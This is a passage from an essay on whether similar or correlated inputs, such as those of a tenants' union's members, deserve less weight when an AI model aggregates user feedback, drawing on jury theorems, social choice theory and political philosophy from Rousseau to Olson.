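A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some things that voters can share even if they never meet, such as evidence, concepts, methods and the heat of the room. If one juror is right, the shared evidence is more likely to have been sound, so the other jurors are more likely to be right too.

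To remove this kind of dependence, theorists ask whether votes are independent given their common causes. Once an observer knows what the shared witness said and how hot the room was, she may learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. She must also hold the truth fixed. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, for example, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty, even if each reasons alone.

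Holding more facts about a case fixed makes it more plausible that jurors' votes are independent, but less plausible that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Given that fact, jurors' votes may well be independent, but most of them will be wrong, so Condorcet's competence premise fails. If we hold fixed only whether the defendant is guilty, jurors may be right more often than not across all cases, but their errors are not independent, because some cases contain misleading evidence and others don't.

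Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore use a weaker premise about competence. Voters may do badly on some problems, but they must be at least as likely to face a problem they get right 70 per cent of the time as one they get right 30 per cent of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of values equally far above and below one half. If votes are also independent given the common causes, larger groups are more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If a city's voters all depend on a newspaper that points them the right way on 90 per cent of questions and the wrong way on the rest, they can't do better than 90 per cent, however many vote. The lower mix of questions in the earlier table violates this weaker premise, which is why adding voters made that group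 worse.

An aggregator usually can't tell whether the newspaper is right this time, so it shouldn't give the readers full weight just because they are independent given what they have all read. It needs to know how strongly their errors are correlated given the right answer, while the newspaper's reliability is still uncertain.

### Why raw agreement is a bad measure

People can also agree because they are good at finding the right answer, and this is the main objection to discounting similar input. Two independent voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right 81 per cent of the time and both be wrong 1 per cent of the time, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. Two who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree only 52 per cent of the time. A discount based on raw agreement would therefore take more weight away from the more accurate pair.

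Discounting votes by their raw correlation could heavily penalise accurate voters. If the two answers are correct equally often, the raw correlation between the votes of two independent people is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that each is right. It is 0.64 for voters who are right 90 per cent of the time and 0.04 for those who are right 60 per cent of the time. With these figures, the formula for the effective number would count 1,000 of the more accurate voters as fewer than two people and 1,000 of the less accurate as about 24. Errors are independent in both groups, so the effective number should be 1,000. The reports of the fifty nurses who separately noticed one faulty pump would be discounted in the same way. The manager of a funding round has likewise complained that a rule for discounting similar donors penalises agreement.

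A fairer measure is conditional agreement, which compares people's answers with the right answer held fixed. The aggregator can count shared errors on questions with known answers. On 200 such questions, two independent voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be wrong about twice. If one copied the other, they would both be wrong about 20 times. Their accuracy would be the same in both cases, so the aggregator could detect the copying only from the overlap in their mistakes.

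This solution works only if the aggregator has enough questions with known answers and the same causes are at work on the questions to be settled. Two people who read the same newspaper may share no errors on a test about wages, where the paper is reliable, and then make the same mistake about rents. People who control fake accounts could also answer the test questions carefully and coordinate only on the question they care about. Still, the objection undermines only the crudest version of the discount.

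### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers have argued about what a follower's opinion adds to the leader's. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when experts disagree and one side has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman argues that their agreement still gives the novice no further reason to believe the guru.

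His argument uses Bayes' rule, under which a piece of evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis H in proportion to how much more likely the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Suppose that a leader, X, believes H. The novice multiplies her odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If she then learns that a second person, Y, also believes H, she multiplies again by

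P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

For a blind follower both of these probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Goldman points out that Y doesn't have to be a blind follower for this to happen. If Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. This could be the case if Y saw the event herself, or if she listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws in them.

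Followers' agreement can be substantial evidence that a leader is right even if each follower checks her only slightly, provided there are many of them. Suppose that a union official has 299 followers, each of whom always agrees when she is right and would notice 1 per cent of her mistakes. One member's agreement is almost no evidence. But if the members notice mistakes independently and would say so, the chance that all 299 agree with a mistaken official is 0.99^299, or about 5 per cent. Their unanimity then multiplies the odds that she is right by about 20, which is equivalent to adding about 7.4 ordinary votes to her own weight. It is worth much less if they all have the same blind spots or if dissenters stay silent.

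Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth. He argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number. People choose whom to follow, which is one reason to doubt the principle. If tenants tend to trust officials who have been right before, a large following is evidence that an official is reliable, even if no follower checks what she says on this occasion. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly replies that people who rely on others can still monitor them for reasons to stop trusting them.

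However, choosing a leader well adds only limited evidence. Suppose the novice doesn't know whether an official is right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. She might conclude from a big following that the figure is 90, which would raise the bloc's weight from somewhere above one vote towards 5.4. If the followers do nothing beyond choosing their leader, adding more of them can't raise the weight above 5.4.

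Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. After a few matching choices, it can be reasonable for the next person to go along even if her own evidence points the other way. Her choice then reveals nothing about that evidence, and the same is true of everyone who follows for the same reason. The totals don't distinguish these later choices from the early ones, which do carry information.

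Barnett's *Belief Dependence* assesses agreement by what an observer should have expected beforehand. If the observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs would be alone. An aggregator can therefore ask how surprising it is, given the official's answer, that the members gave the same one. This test needs care when agreement is likely but not certain. Two independent experts who are each right 90 per cent of the time are more likely to agree than two independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, yet the experts' agreement multiplies the odds by 81 and the other pair's by only 2.25. An aggregator that discounted agreement simply in proportion to its predictability would again give competent people too little weight.

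According to Pivato, David Estlund showed in 1994 that deference to opinion leaders can also make majority decisions more accurate under some conditions. If everyone copies a leader who is right 90 per cent of the time, the group is also right 90 per cent of the time. A group of independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time needs about 40 members to match that. A committee of 15 such voters would therefore do better by following the leader, but a town of 10,000 would do much worse. An aggregator that could collect the committee members' own judgements as well as the leader's would do at least as well as following the leader, if it gave each judgement the right weight.

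Much of the practical disagreement is about what to assume when nobody knows how people formed their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that one expert's holding an opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it, and so may go by the number of experts on each side. Goldman replied that experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third parties, which makes independence a poor default. His reply seems right for experts, and it applies even more clearly to the public, who mostly learn about wages and rents from a few common sources. But it is a reason to doubt everyone's independence, including that of people who belong to no organisation.

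### The tenants' union on a factual question

Suppose the tenants' union's 300 members and the 700 unaffiliated users are asked whether rents rose faster than wages. As before, all the members choose A, and the other users choose B by 400 to 300. Assume that the unaffiliated users vote independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, while the members all copy an official who is right 90 per cent of the time. The members' 300 votes together should then count as much as 5.4 unaffiliated votes. B leads by 100 among the unaffiliated users, so it is almost certainly correct.

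The unaffiliated users probably aren't independent, however. If their errors correlate at 0.05, the 700 of them carry about as much information as 19.5 independent users. B's lead shrinks roughly in proportion, from 100 votes to about 2.8, so the union's 5.4 votes make A more likely to be right. But if the union's official is right only 60 per cent of the time, the union should count as one vote, and B remains ahead. An aggregator that discounted only the union would choose B in both cases, because it would correct for the correlation indicated by a membership list but not for the correlation among people who had read the same news.

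## When the inputs express interests rather than judgements

A heavy discount on the tenants' union makes sense when its members all repeat one official's view of a fact. If they are reporting what would help them, their answers don't concern one shared fact. For example, users might be asked whether the model should first explain how to contest a rent increase (A) or how to budget for it (B). As before, all 300 members and 300 of the unaffiliated users choose A, and the other 400 choose B.

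### The argument from equality

The case for counting every member fully has three premises:

1. Equal stakes deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. A person's stake does not shrink because other people have the same one.
3. An input that reports an interest should get the weight that the interest deserves.

If all three are true, similarity alone is no reason to discount an input.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) traces the first premise through John Stuart Mill to Jeremy Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The premise applies only when people have equal stakes. If the union's members faced larger rent increases than other users, that would be a reason to give them more weight.

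The second premise is usually hard to deny. A tenant whose rent goes up by £100 a month has to find that money whether or not her neighbours' rents go up too. There are exceptions, such as a fixed relief fund divided among claimants, where each claimant's stake shrinks as their number grows. But the aggregator can work out those stakes from the size of the fund and the number of claimants, without knowing how similarly they voted.

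The third premise causes more practical trouble, because people don't always report their own interests.

The argument also assumes that interests add up across people, which some philosophers doubt. In 1977 John Taurek argued that someone who can rescue either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them. Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978): "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. He compares Taurek's view to a unanimity rule, which gives everyone the same veto and so treats people equally without letting larger numbers win.

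If Muñoz is right, equality alone doesn't prove that 600 users should prevail over 400. But this gives little support for discounting the union. If an aggregation rule lets 400 unaffiliated users outvote 300, it already gives weight to numbers, so there would have to be some further reason to discount union members. Nothing in Taurek's view implies that one person's loss is smaller because others suffer it too.

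### What a discount gives up

Anonymity requires that swapping who submitted which input leave the result unchanged. Suppose each union member has a weight of one quarter, so that B wins by 400 to 375. If 17 members exchange ballots with 17 unaffiliated users who chose B, there are still 600 ballots for A and 400 for B, but A now wins by 387.75 to 387.25. The rule violates anonymity because the winner depends on who holds which view.

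A rule that discounts people for their past agreement is still anonymous in a weaker sense, because the result would stay the same if two users exchanged their entire records, past answers included. But two people with the same stake in today's question would still get different weights because of how they had answered other questions.

May (1952) showed in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that, when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: anonymity, neutrality, decisiveness and positive responsiveness. Neutrality means that if everyone's preferences between the options are reversed, the result reverses too. Decisiveness means that the rule always produces a result, which may be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that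 option wins.

In the proof, anonymity means that only the vote totals matter. If the totals are equal, swapping the options leaves them unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. By responsiveness, one extra vote then breaks the tie, and further votes for the same side can't undo that.

A discount that lets 400 people outvote 600 therefore has to break at least one of the four conditions. Discounting people on a membership list breaks anonymity. Merging all identical answers preserves anonymity but breaks responsiveness, because the result stays tied at one vote each however many people switch sides, until one side is empty. Losing anonymity bears more directly on equality than losing responsiveness does. Muñoz notes that May used "egalitarian" as another word for "anonymous".

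One can accept May's theorem without accepting its conditions. The weights that Shapley and Grofman recommend for voters of unequal competence also violate anonymity, which is justified if the question has a right answer. But when the inputs express needs, differences in competence don't justify counting one person's need for less than another's.

### When correlation raises the weight

In some voting systems, correlation should increase a group's weight. One example is a council in which each district has one delegate, who casts an undivided vote on behalf of everyone there. The Council of Ministers of the European Union works roughly like this, with a minister from each country.

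The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that delegates' votes should be weighted in proportion to the square root of their district's population. If n citizens vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side, the probability that one citizen's vote decides the district's result is about √(2/(πn)). This probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so Penrose's weights give citizens of large and small districts equal influence.

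Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, aim instead to maximise citizens' total expected satisfaction. They show that, if preferences in different districts are independent, a delegate's best weight is the expected surplus of citizens who agree with her vote over those who disagree. If 62 per cent agree and 38 per cent don't, the surplus is 24 per cent of the population. Within a district, independent citizens mostly cancel one another out, so the surplus grows only with the square root of their number, whereas it grows in proportion to their number if they all want the same thing.

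To see how quickly this matters, count each citizen as +1 or −1 and let r be the correlation between any two citizens of a district. The standard deviation of the district's margin is then

√(n(1 + (n − 1)r)).

The factor 1 + (n − 1)r multiplies n here, whereas it divides n in the formula for the effective number. The expected surplus is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, so the last column below approximates how much more weight the larger district's delegate should have.

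| Correlation within each district | Typical margin, 10,000 people | Typical margin, 1,000,000 people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 141 | 10,050 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 2,238 | 223,609 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.05 reduces a thousand people's estimates to the equivalent of about twenty independent ones, but when the inputs express interests, the same correlation raises the larger district's weight almost to its share of the population.

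Barberà and Jackson derive the two extremes by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree with each other and are independent of other blocks. If larger countries have more blocks of the same size, weights should be proportional to the square root of population, at least when there are many blocks. If larger countries have the same number of blocks but each block is bigger, weights should be proportional to population. The two assumptions match two rival plans for the European Union. The square-root weights explained 96 per cent of the variation in the weights of the Nice Treaty of 2000, compared with 81 per cent for population. The draft constitution of 2003 used population directly.

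Election results fit the square-root rule poorly. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so if voters were independent, its vote share would vary about one-sixth as much. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the rule on presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The rule predicts that a state's percentage margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of its number of voters, an exponent of 0.5, but the best-fitting exponent was only 0.16. When they removed national swings and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states, the exponent rose to 0.494. They attribute the difference to local, regional and national swings in opinion, and conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair".

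These data show how people voted, and people don't always vote for what would benefit them. A swing can come from a shared economic interest, or from a false story that everyone read. In the second case, giving the district more weight increases the influence of the mistake.

If the tenants' union sent one delegate and its members' interests were unrelated, her vote should have a weight of about 14. If all the members had the same interest, it should have a weight of 300, one for each member. When members vote for themselves, each vote has a weight of one and opposing votes cancel in the total, which is why Barberà and Jackson call a single direct vote the most efficient case. Correlation can therefore raise a delegate's weight to the number of people she represents, but it never justifies giving a member more than one vote.

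### Inputs that mix interest and judgement

People rarely label an input as an interest or a judgement, and mixing the two can produce a result that neither benefits the majority nor matches its judgement. Jonathan Wolff gave an example in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), retold in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024). Forty per cent of voters would benefit from option A and vote for it. The other 60 per cent would benefit from B but vote for the option they think is in the common good, and a fifth of them think that is A. So A wins with 52 per cent, although it benefits a minority and only 20 per cent of the population believe it is in the common good.

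An aggregator can reduce the problem by asking about interests and judgements separately. It could ask tenants whether they would rather have lower rents or more new homes, and then whether a rent cap would lower rents. Everyone's answer to the first question would count equally, while 300 answers copied from one briefing might count as only one piece of evidence on the second. Discounting the copied answers doesn't slight the tenants who gave them. If they want lower rents and the briefing is wrong about caps, counting their shared mistake 300 times could raise their rents.

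Separate questions also have a weakness, since anyone who knows that preferences get full weight can present a factual belief as a preference. Mill's solution was to combine everything in one ballot. Turner (2024) explains in *What justifies electoral voice?* that Mill wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class but give extra votes to people whose education made them better judges. But the extra votes also give educated people more weight when they vote for their own interests.

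Members may also rely on an official to tell them what would help them, which does less damage than copying her view of a fact that is the same for everyone. Suppose each unaffiliated user has a 0.9 probability of knowing which answer suits her. The union's 300 members all have the same interest, and their official has the same probability of identifying it correctly. Following one unaffiliated user's ballot satisfies, on average, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 more people than it disappoints. Following the union's choice satisfies 300 × 0.8 = 240 more. The bloc should get 300 times the weight of a single ballot, even though it contains only one person's judgement, because 300 people gain when the official is right and lose when she is wrong.

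This calculation again uses Barberà and Jackson's expected surplus. It assumes that either answer was equally likely to suit anyone beforehand and that the members' interests are unrelated to those of the other users. If the official were right only 60 per cent of the time, the surplus would fall to 60, or 75 ordinary ballots. B would then win, because A needs the union to count for more than 100 ballots.

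A union can also have its members submit something other than their own preferences. Suppose 180 members would benefit from A and 120 from B, but all 300 agree to vote for whichever most of them prefer. If they voted separately, B would win by 520 to 480. With the pact, A wins by 600 to 400. Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that such a pact can increase its members' voting power while reducing average power across the electorate. In his simple model, the coalition size that is best for its members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 44 people out of 1,000.

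In this case the third premise of the equality argument fails, because 120 of the inputs misreport their senders' interests. The bloc's true surplus is 60, and an aggregator that knew this could give the bloc a weight of 60. It usually wouldn't know, so it would do better to ask each member privately.

### Correcting the sample

Organised people may be unrepresentative of everyone who shares their interest. Organised tenants, for example, may have more free time or more hostile landlords than other tenants. This is a good reason to adjust the count, but the adjustment depends on who is missing, not on how similar the respondents are.

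Survey researchers face the problem whenever they use cluster sampling, which means choosing a few groups, such as apartment buildings, and interviewing people within them. This saves travel, but neighbours share a landlord and a broken boiler, so their answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.05, 300 tenants in one building reveal about as much about the city's tenants as 19 chosen separately. The researcher can visit more buildings or report a wider margin of error.

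The 300 tenants are expressing interests, but the researcher is also using their answers as evidence about people she never interviewed. Correlation weakens that evidence, though not the tenants' own claim to a working boiler. If the question concerned only their building, she could simply count them.

Reweighting instead corrects for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample. It weights each response by the group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. Suppose the decision affects all 10,000 of the model's users, and 300 of the 1,000 who answered are union members. The right weight for a member depends on how many of the 10,000 belong to the union.

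| Union members among all 10,000 users | Weight of a member relative to an unaffiliated user | Estimated support for A | Estimated support for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 4,857 | 5,143 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 2.33 | 7,143 | 2,857 |

In the top row, members were more likely than other users to answer, so each member's response stands for fewer people. In the bottom row, they were less likely to answer, so their weight goes up, which a similarity discount could not do. Respondents have unequal weights in both rows so that each of the 10,000 users counts once. If everybody answered, this correction would disappear, but a discount on the union would remain.

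Reweighting still depends on the members who answered resembling those who didn't. If only the most active members responded, multiplying their answers by the union's size would attribute their views to all the other members. Inviting a random selection of users is safer, provided most of them reply.

### Blocs that always win

Equal weight has a more serious problem when the same people lose every time. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters repeatedly vote on white supremacy. Every vote has equal weight, all white voters vote yes and all black voters vote no, so white supremacy always passes.

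Philosophers disagree about whether a member of the losing group has less power than a member of the winning group, or is only less successful. Arash Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), argues that having numbers on one's side is a form of power, and that equality therefore sometimes requires formally unequal institutions such as federalism. Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter had voted no, the others would still have voted yes, so he doesn't control their votes. They compare him to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it, and who has no power over the weather even though rain usually follows his prayers.

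Both sides agree that the minority has a serious complaint, but discounting the majority's votes for their similarity is a poor remedy. If 100 people divide into the same blocs of 60 and 40 on every question, a modest discount on the 60 doesn't change any result. Once each of their votes counts for less than two thirds of a vote, the 40 win every time, so the larger group always loses instead.

Another answer is proportionality, which gives each bloc influence equal to its share of the people. Over ten equally important decisions, the 60 would get their way on six and the 40 on four. The table shows how many times people get the result they want, out of a possible 1,000.

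| Rule | Decisions the 60 win | Decisions the 40 win | Times someone gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule with equal weights | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Weight below two thirds for the 60 | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| One vote per bloc, with ties broken by coin toss | 5 on average | 5 on average | 500 |
| Proportionality | 6 | 4 | 520 |

Under proportionality, the aggregator doesn't need to know why the members of a bloc agree. The members also gain nothing by hiding their connection, since two blocs of 30 would get three decisions each, for the same total of six. Swapping individuals between the blocs leaves the division at six to four, which preserves anonymity. Developers of a model that answers many kinds of prompt could apply proportionality across its answers, and some training methods attempt this.

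Proportionality lowers the total from 600 to 520 because each decision that moves to the smaller bloc disappoints 60 people to please 40. But if the 40 can choose the decisions they care about most, and each of them has more than one and a half times as much at stake in those as a member of the 60, moving those decisions to them increases total satisfaction.

If a decision can't be divided, the only option left is a lottery that gives one side a 60 per cent chance and the other 40. Muñoz reports an objection from Nien-Hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, who argue in the context of rescue that a chance of a good is not a good. The objection applies here too, because a tenant who loses the draw still has to live with the result.

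Proportionality also depends on both blocs having legitimate interests at stake. If 40 per cent of users believe something false about rents, the model shouldn't repeat it in 40 per cent of its answers. In Ingham and Kolodny's example, a proportional division would still let white supremacy pass two times out of three. The black voters need protection that doesn't depend on their share of the vote, such as the individual rights that *When Should the Majority Rule?* lists among the limits on majorities.

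## Organised groups as legitimate participants

The tenants' union is a group of 300 people who agree, but it is also an organisation with officials, a newsletter and dues. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether such organisations harm public decisions or improve them, and an aggregator who discounts the union's input takes a side.

### Rousseau's complaint about factions

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), separates the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is a sum of private interests. He expected that if well-informed citizens decided without communicating, their private differences would cancel out and leave the general will. Once factions form, he argued, the state in effect has one vote per association rather than one per citizen, and if one association outgrows all the others, its private view wins.

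Factions interfere with the cancelling of private interests. Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on private interests alone, and each person's interest is equally likely to favour either side. If the interests are independent, one side typically leads by about √1,000, or 32 votes (the standard deviation of the margin). If the citizens instead belong to factions that each vote as one, the typical margin is the square root of the sum of the factions' squared sizes.

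| How the 1,000 citizens divide | Typical margin from private interests |
|---|---|
| No factions | 32 votes |
| 100 factions of 10 | 100 votes |
| 10 factions of 100 | 316 votes |
| One faction of 550 and nine of 50 | 570 votes |

Suppose other citizens, who considered only the common interest, gave one option a lead of 150 votes. That lead would usually survive in the first two cases but often disappear in the last two.

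Rousseau's remedies fit this pattern. He would have preferred no partial societies, with each citizen thinking "only his own thoughts". Failing that, he wanted as many as possible, with none much bigger than the rest. He did not propose giving less weight to the votes of a faction's members. In a note to the previous chapter, he insists that every vote must count if a will is to be general, and that "any exclusion is a breach of generality". A discount is milder than exclusion, but he probably would not have welcomed it.

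### What exactly is wrong with a faction

Grofman and Feld (1988) read Rousseau through Condorcet's jury theorem in *Rousseau's General Will*. On their reading, there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and a vote of the whole assembly is the most reliable way to find it. Factions then do harm because they reduce the effective number of voters from the number of citizens to the number of blocs. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debated this reading in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, which ended with a rejoinder from Grofman and Feld.

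Estlund pointed out that the argument assumes a bloc is no more accurate than its average member. That may be true if the members follow a leader, but a bloc that settles its line by an internal majority vote is usually more accurate than its average member. Grofman and Feld replied with an example of nine voters in three groups of three. Each group takes an internal majority vote and then votes as a bloc. If every voter is right with probability p, this arrangement lowers the accuracy of the whole by

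27p⁴(1 − p)⁴(2p − 1),

which is never much more than two percentage points. For p = 0.6, accuracy falls from 73.3 to about 71.6 per cent. A single bloc of five that decides everything does more damage, lowering accuracy to 68.3 per cent. In the worst case, two people control a caucus of three, which controls a caucus of five, which controls all nine. Accuracy then drops to 60 per cent, the same as for one person.

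When voters differ in competence, a bloc can even improve accuracy. Grofman and Feld imagine three people who are right 90 per cent of the time and six who are right 60 per cent of the time. An equal vote among the nine is right 91 per cent of the time. This rises to 94 per cent if the three best form a ruling bloc with two of the others, but falls to 68 per cent if five of the weaker members form it. How much a bloc harms accuracy depends on who is in it and how they reach their position.

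Estlund's other, more fundamental objection is that a voter in a faction asks what is good for the faction, while the other voters ask what is good for everyone. Rousseau similarly complained that a man who sells his vote answers a different question from the one the state asked him. If Estlund is right, reducing the faction's weight does not solve the problem, because 75 answers to the wrong question are no better as evidence than 300. Grofman and Feld agreed that this shift was a serious danger. But it is a fault only if the aggregation was meant to collect judgements about the common good. Users who were asked what would help them, and who chose the answer that helps tenants, have answered correctly.

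Waldron objected to the idea that discussion destroys independence. He argued that a member's vote depends on an official's if she votes for A just because the official does, but that she is still voting independently if the official's argument convinces her. He also suggested that Rousseau may have meant intrigue by "communication", and Estlund cited a later text in which Rousseau has citizens state their views and give reasons before they vote.

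Waldron's distinction between persuading people and giving them orders is important, but it is less useful to an aggregator, because an argument with a subtle error may lead all 300 members to the same wrong conclusion. Like followers who check their leader, the members add more evidence than people who merely copy, but less than 300 separate investigations would.

*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that Rousseau took the majority's opinion to constitute the general will, whereas the jury theorem treats a majority as evidence of something independent of the vote. On that view, Rousseau was not talking about accuracy, so the effective number of voters can't explain what is wrong with factions.

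### Madison's alternative

James Madison, later a US president, argued in *The Federalist 10*, a 1787 newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, that a free country had to live with factions. He defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the community's lasting interests. People can therefore agree and organise without being a faction. The tenants' union would be one only if it wanted something that wronged other people or harmed the community.

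Madison saw two ways to remove the causes of faction. A government could abolish liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or it could give everyone the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. People reason imperfectly, and they own different amounts and kinds of property, so creditors and debtors, for example, will always want different laws. When a legislature votes on private debts, both sides are judging their own case. Madison concluded that a government could only try to control the effects of faction.

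Madison relied on ordinary voting to defeat a minority faction, since everyone else can outvote it. He worried more about a majority faction, because an ordinary vote gives it whatever it wants. His answer was a large republic with elected representatives. A larger country contains more interests, so a single one is less likely to unite a majority, and people with a common bad motive have more trouble finding one another and acting together. Rousseau, unlike Madison, wished there were no factions, but both thought many were safer than a few.

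This gives little reason to discount the tenants' union. The other 700 of the 1,000 users could easily outvote its 300 members. When the union's votes count at full weight, A wins only because 300 people outside the union also chose it.

However, Madison's remedy for minority factions depends on other people voting. In an open consultation or a rating system, most affected people submit nothing, so a small organised group can outnumber everyone else who takes part. His remedy for majority factions has also weakened. He relied partly on distance and distrust to keep people from acting together, but an official can now email three million members as easily as 300.

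### What organisation adds

In the mid-twentieth century, American political scientists known as pluralists treated groups as the ordinary way for citizens to be heard between elections. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), argued that overlapping memberships restrain groups. A tenant who also belongs to a church and owns a few shares will resist a union that attacks the church or the company. He thought unorganised people exert some restraint too, because they might organise if provoked. Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), described a system in which any active and legitimate group could probably make itself heard at some stage of a decision. He acknowledged that Black citizens in the South had not fully belonged to that system.

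The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was organising some of those citizens. In 1956, Alabama sued to expel it from the state, arguing that it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over many of its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP supplied almost everything except the membership lists, and the court fined it $100,000.

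The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It held that group association "undeniably" makes advocacy more effective, and it described the NAACP as the medium through which members expressed their own views. Members whose names had been revealed before had lost jobs and received threats, so forced disclosure would probably drive people away. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, were responsible for any reprisals. The Court answered that those citizens could act on the names only after the state had forced their disclosure. The right to associate has limits, and the Court has since upheld restrictions on groups that engage in crime or invidious discrimination, according to EBSCO's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Alabama*.

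In the case, the NAACP willingly disclosed how many members it had in Alabama but withheld their names. An aggregator who wants to reduce each member's weight needs those names, or something that identifies members equally well. The judgment restrains governments, so a company may ask its users whether they belong to a union. But a tenant who is afraid of her landlord has the same reason not to answer as the NAACP had to withhold the names.

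Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers's *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992) describes several ways associations contribute to democracy. They supply information that officials lack, teach people how to take part in public life, and let people with little money pool what they have. If a union's 300 members each pay £5 a month, they raise £18,000 a year, which could pay for a part-time researcher that few of them could hire alone.

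Organisation can also improve members' views. Jane Mansbridge, in a 1992 response to Cohen and Rogers, emphasised that discussion within and between groups can change people's understanding of their interests. Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), argued that disadvantaged people often need associations of their own to work out what they have in common. A tenant may think her damp flat is bad luck until she goes to a meeting and learns that every flat her landlord owns is damp. Her answers will then be better informed and more like her neighbours'. A rule that discounts similar answers would therefore give her less weight after the meeting than before it.

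Finally, organising can reveal how strongly people feel, which counting each person once doesn't. Dahl was troubled by cases where a majority that hardly cares outvotes a minority that cares a great deal. Three hundred people who give up an evening every month have shown that rents matter to them. But this signal is crude, because giving up an evening is harder for a nurse on night shifts than for someone who has retired, and clicking a link in an email takes almost no effort.

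### Why some interests organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson attacked the pluralists' assumption that people with a common interest will usually act on it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't voluntarily pay for something that benefits them all, even if they all agree that they want it. Each member gets the benefit whether or not she pays, and her payment makes almost no difference to whether the group succeeds.

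Suppose a new rule would let landlords charge a fee. It would cost 100,000 tenants £10 each and bring ten landlords £100,000 each, so each side has £1 million at stake. Suppose also that every £1,000 a side spends on lobbying, up to £20,000, raises its chance of winning by two percentage points.

| | One tenant | One landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the decision | £10 | £100,000 |
| Expected gain from spending £1,000 of one's own | 20p | £2,000 |

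A landlord makes money by lobbying even if the other nine do nothing. If every tenant gave 20p, they would raise £20,000 and improve their chances by 40 points, worth £4 to each tenant. But a single tenant's 20p brings her only about four thousandths of a penny, so if she considers only her own gain, she keeps it. The UC San Diego lecture slides *Collective Action* add that a small group is cheaper to organise.

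Olson expected even small groups to do less than would be best for their members as a whole. When a landlord spends £1,000 and gets £2,000 back, the other nine gain £18,000 between them, which he ignores. If further spending has less and less effect, he will stop too early. A landlord who owns half the buildings has more reason to continue, and the smaller owners can leave him to pay. Olson called this a surprising tendency for the small to exploit the great.

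Olson argued that large groups exist because they compel people to join or offer members something separate from the common goal. He thought most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership, and that the political power of large organisations is a by-product of their other activities. If he is right, a large membership is poor evidence of support for a campaign. Someone who joined a tenants' union for its free legal advice may not care about its position on rent caps. This is a reason not to count each member as a vote, but it matters much less when members submit their own answers.

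People give to causes that would manage without them, and in laboratory games many contribute even when keeping their money would pay better. Olson's argument is therefore too strong if it means that nobody ever contributes without pressure or payment. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson allowed that altruists might act together, though he thought it rarely mattered in practice. His comparison between groups doesn't depend on that claim. Even among fairly generous people, ten landlords with £100,000 each at stake will find it easier to organise than 100,000 tenants with £10 each.

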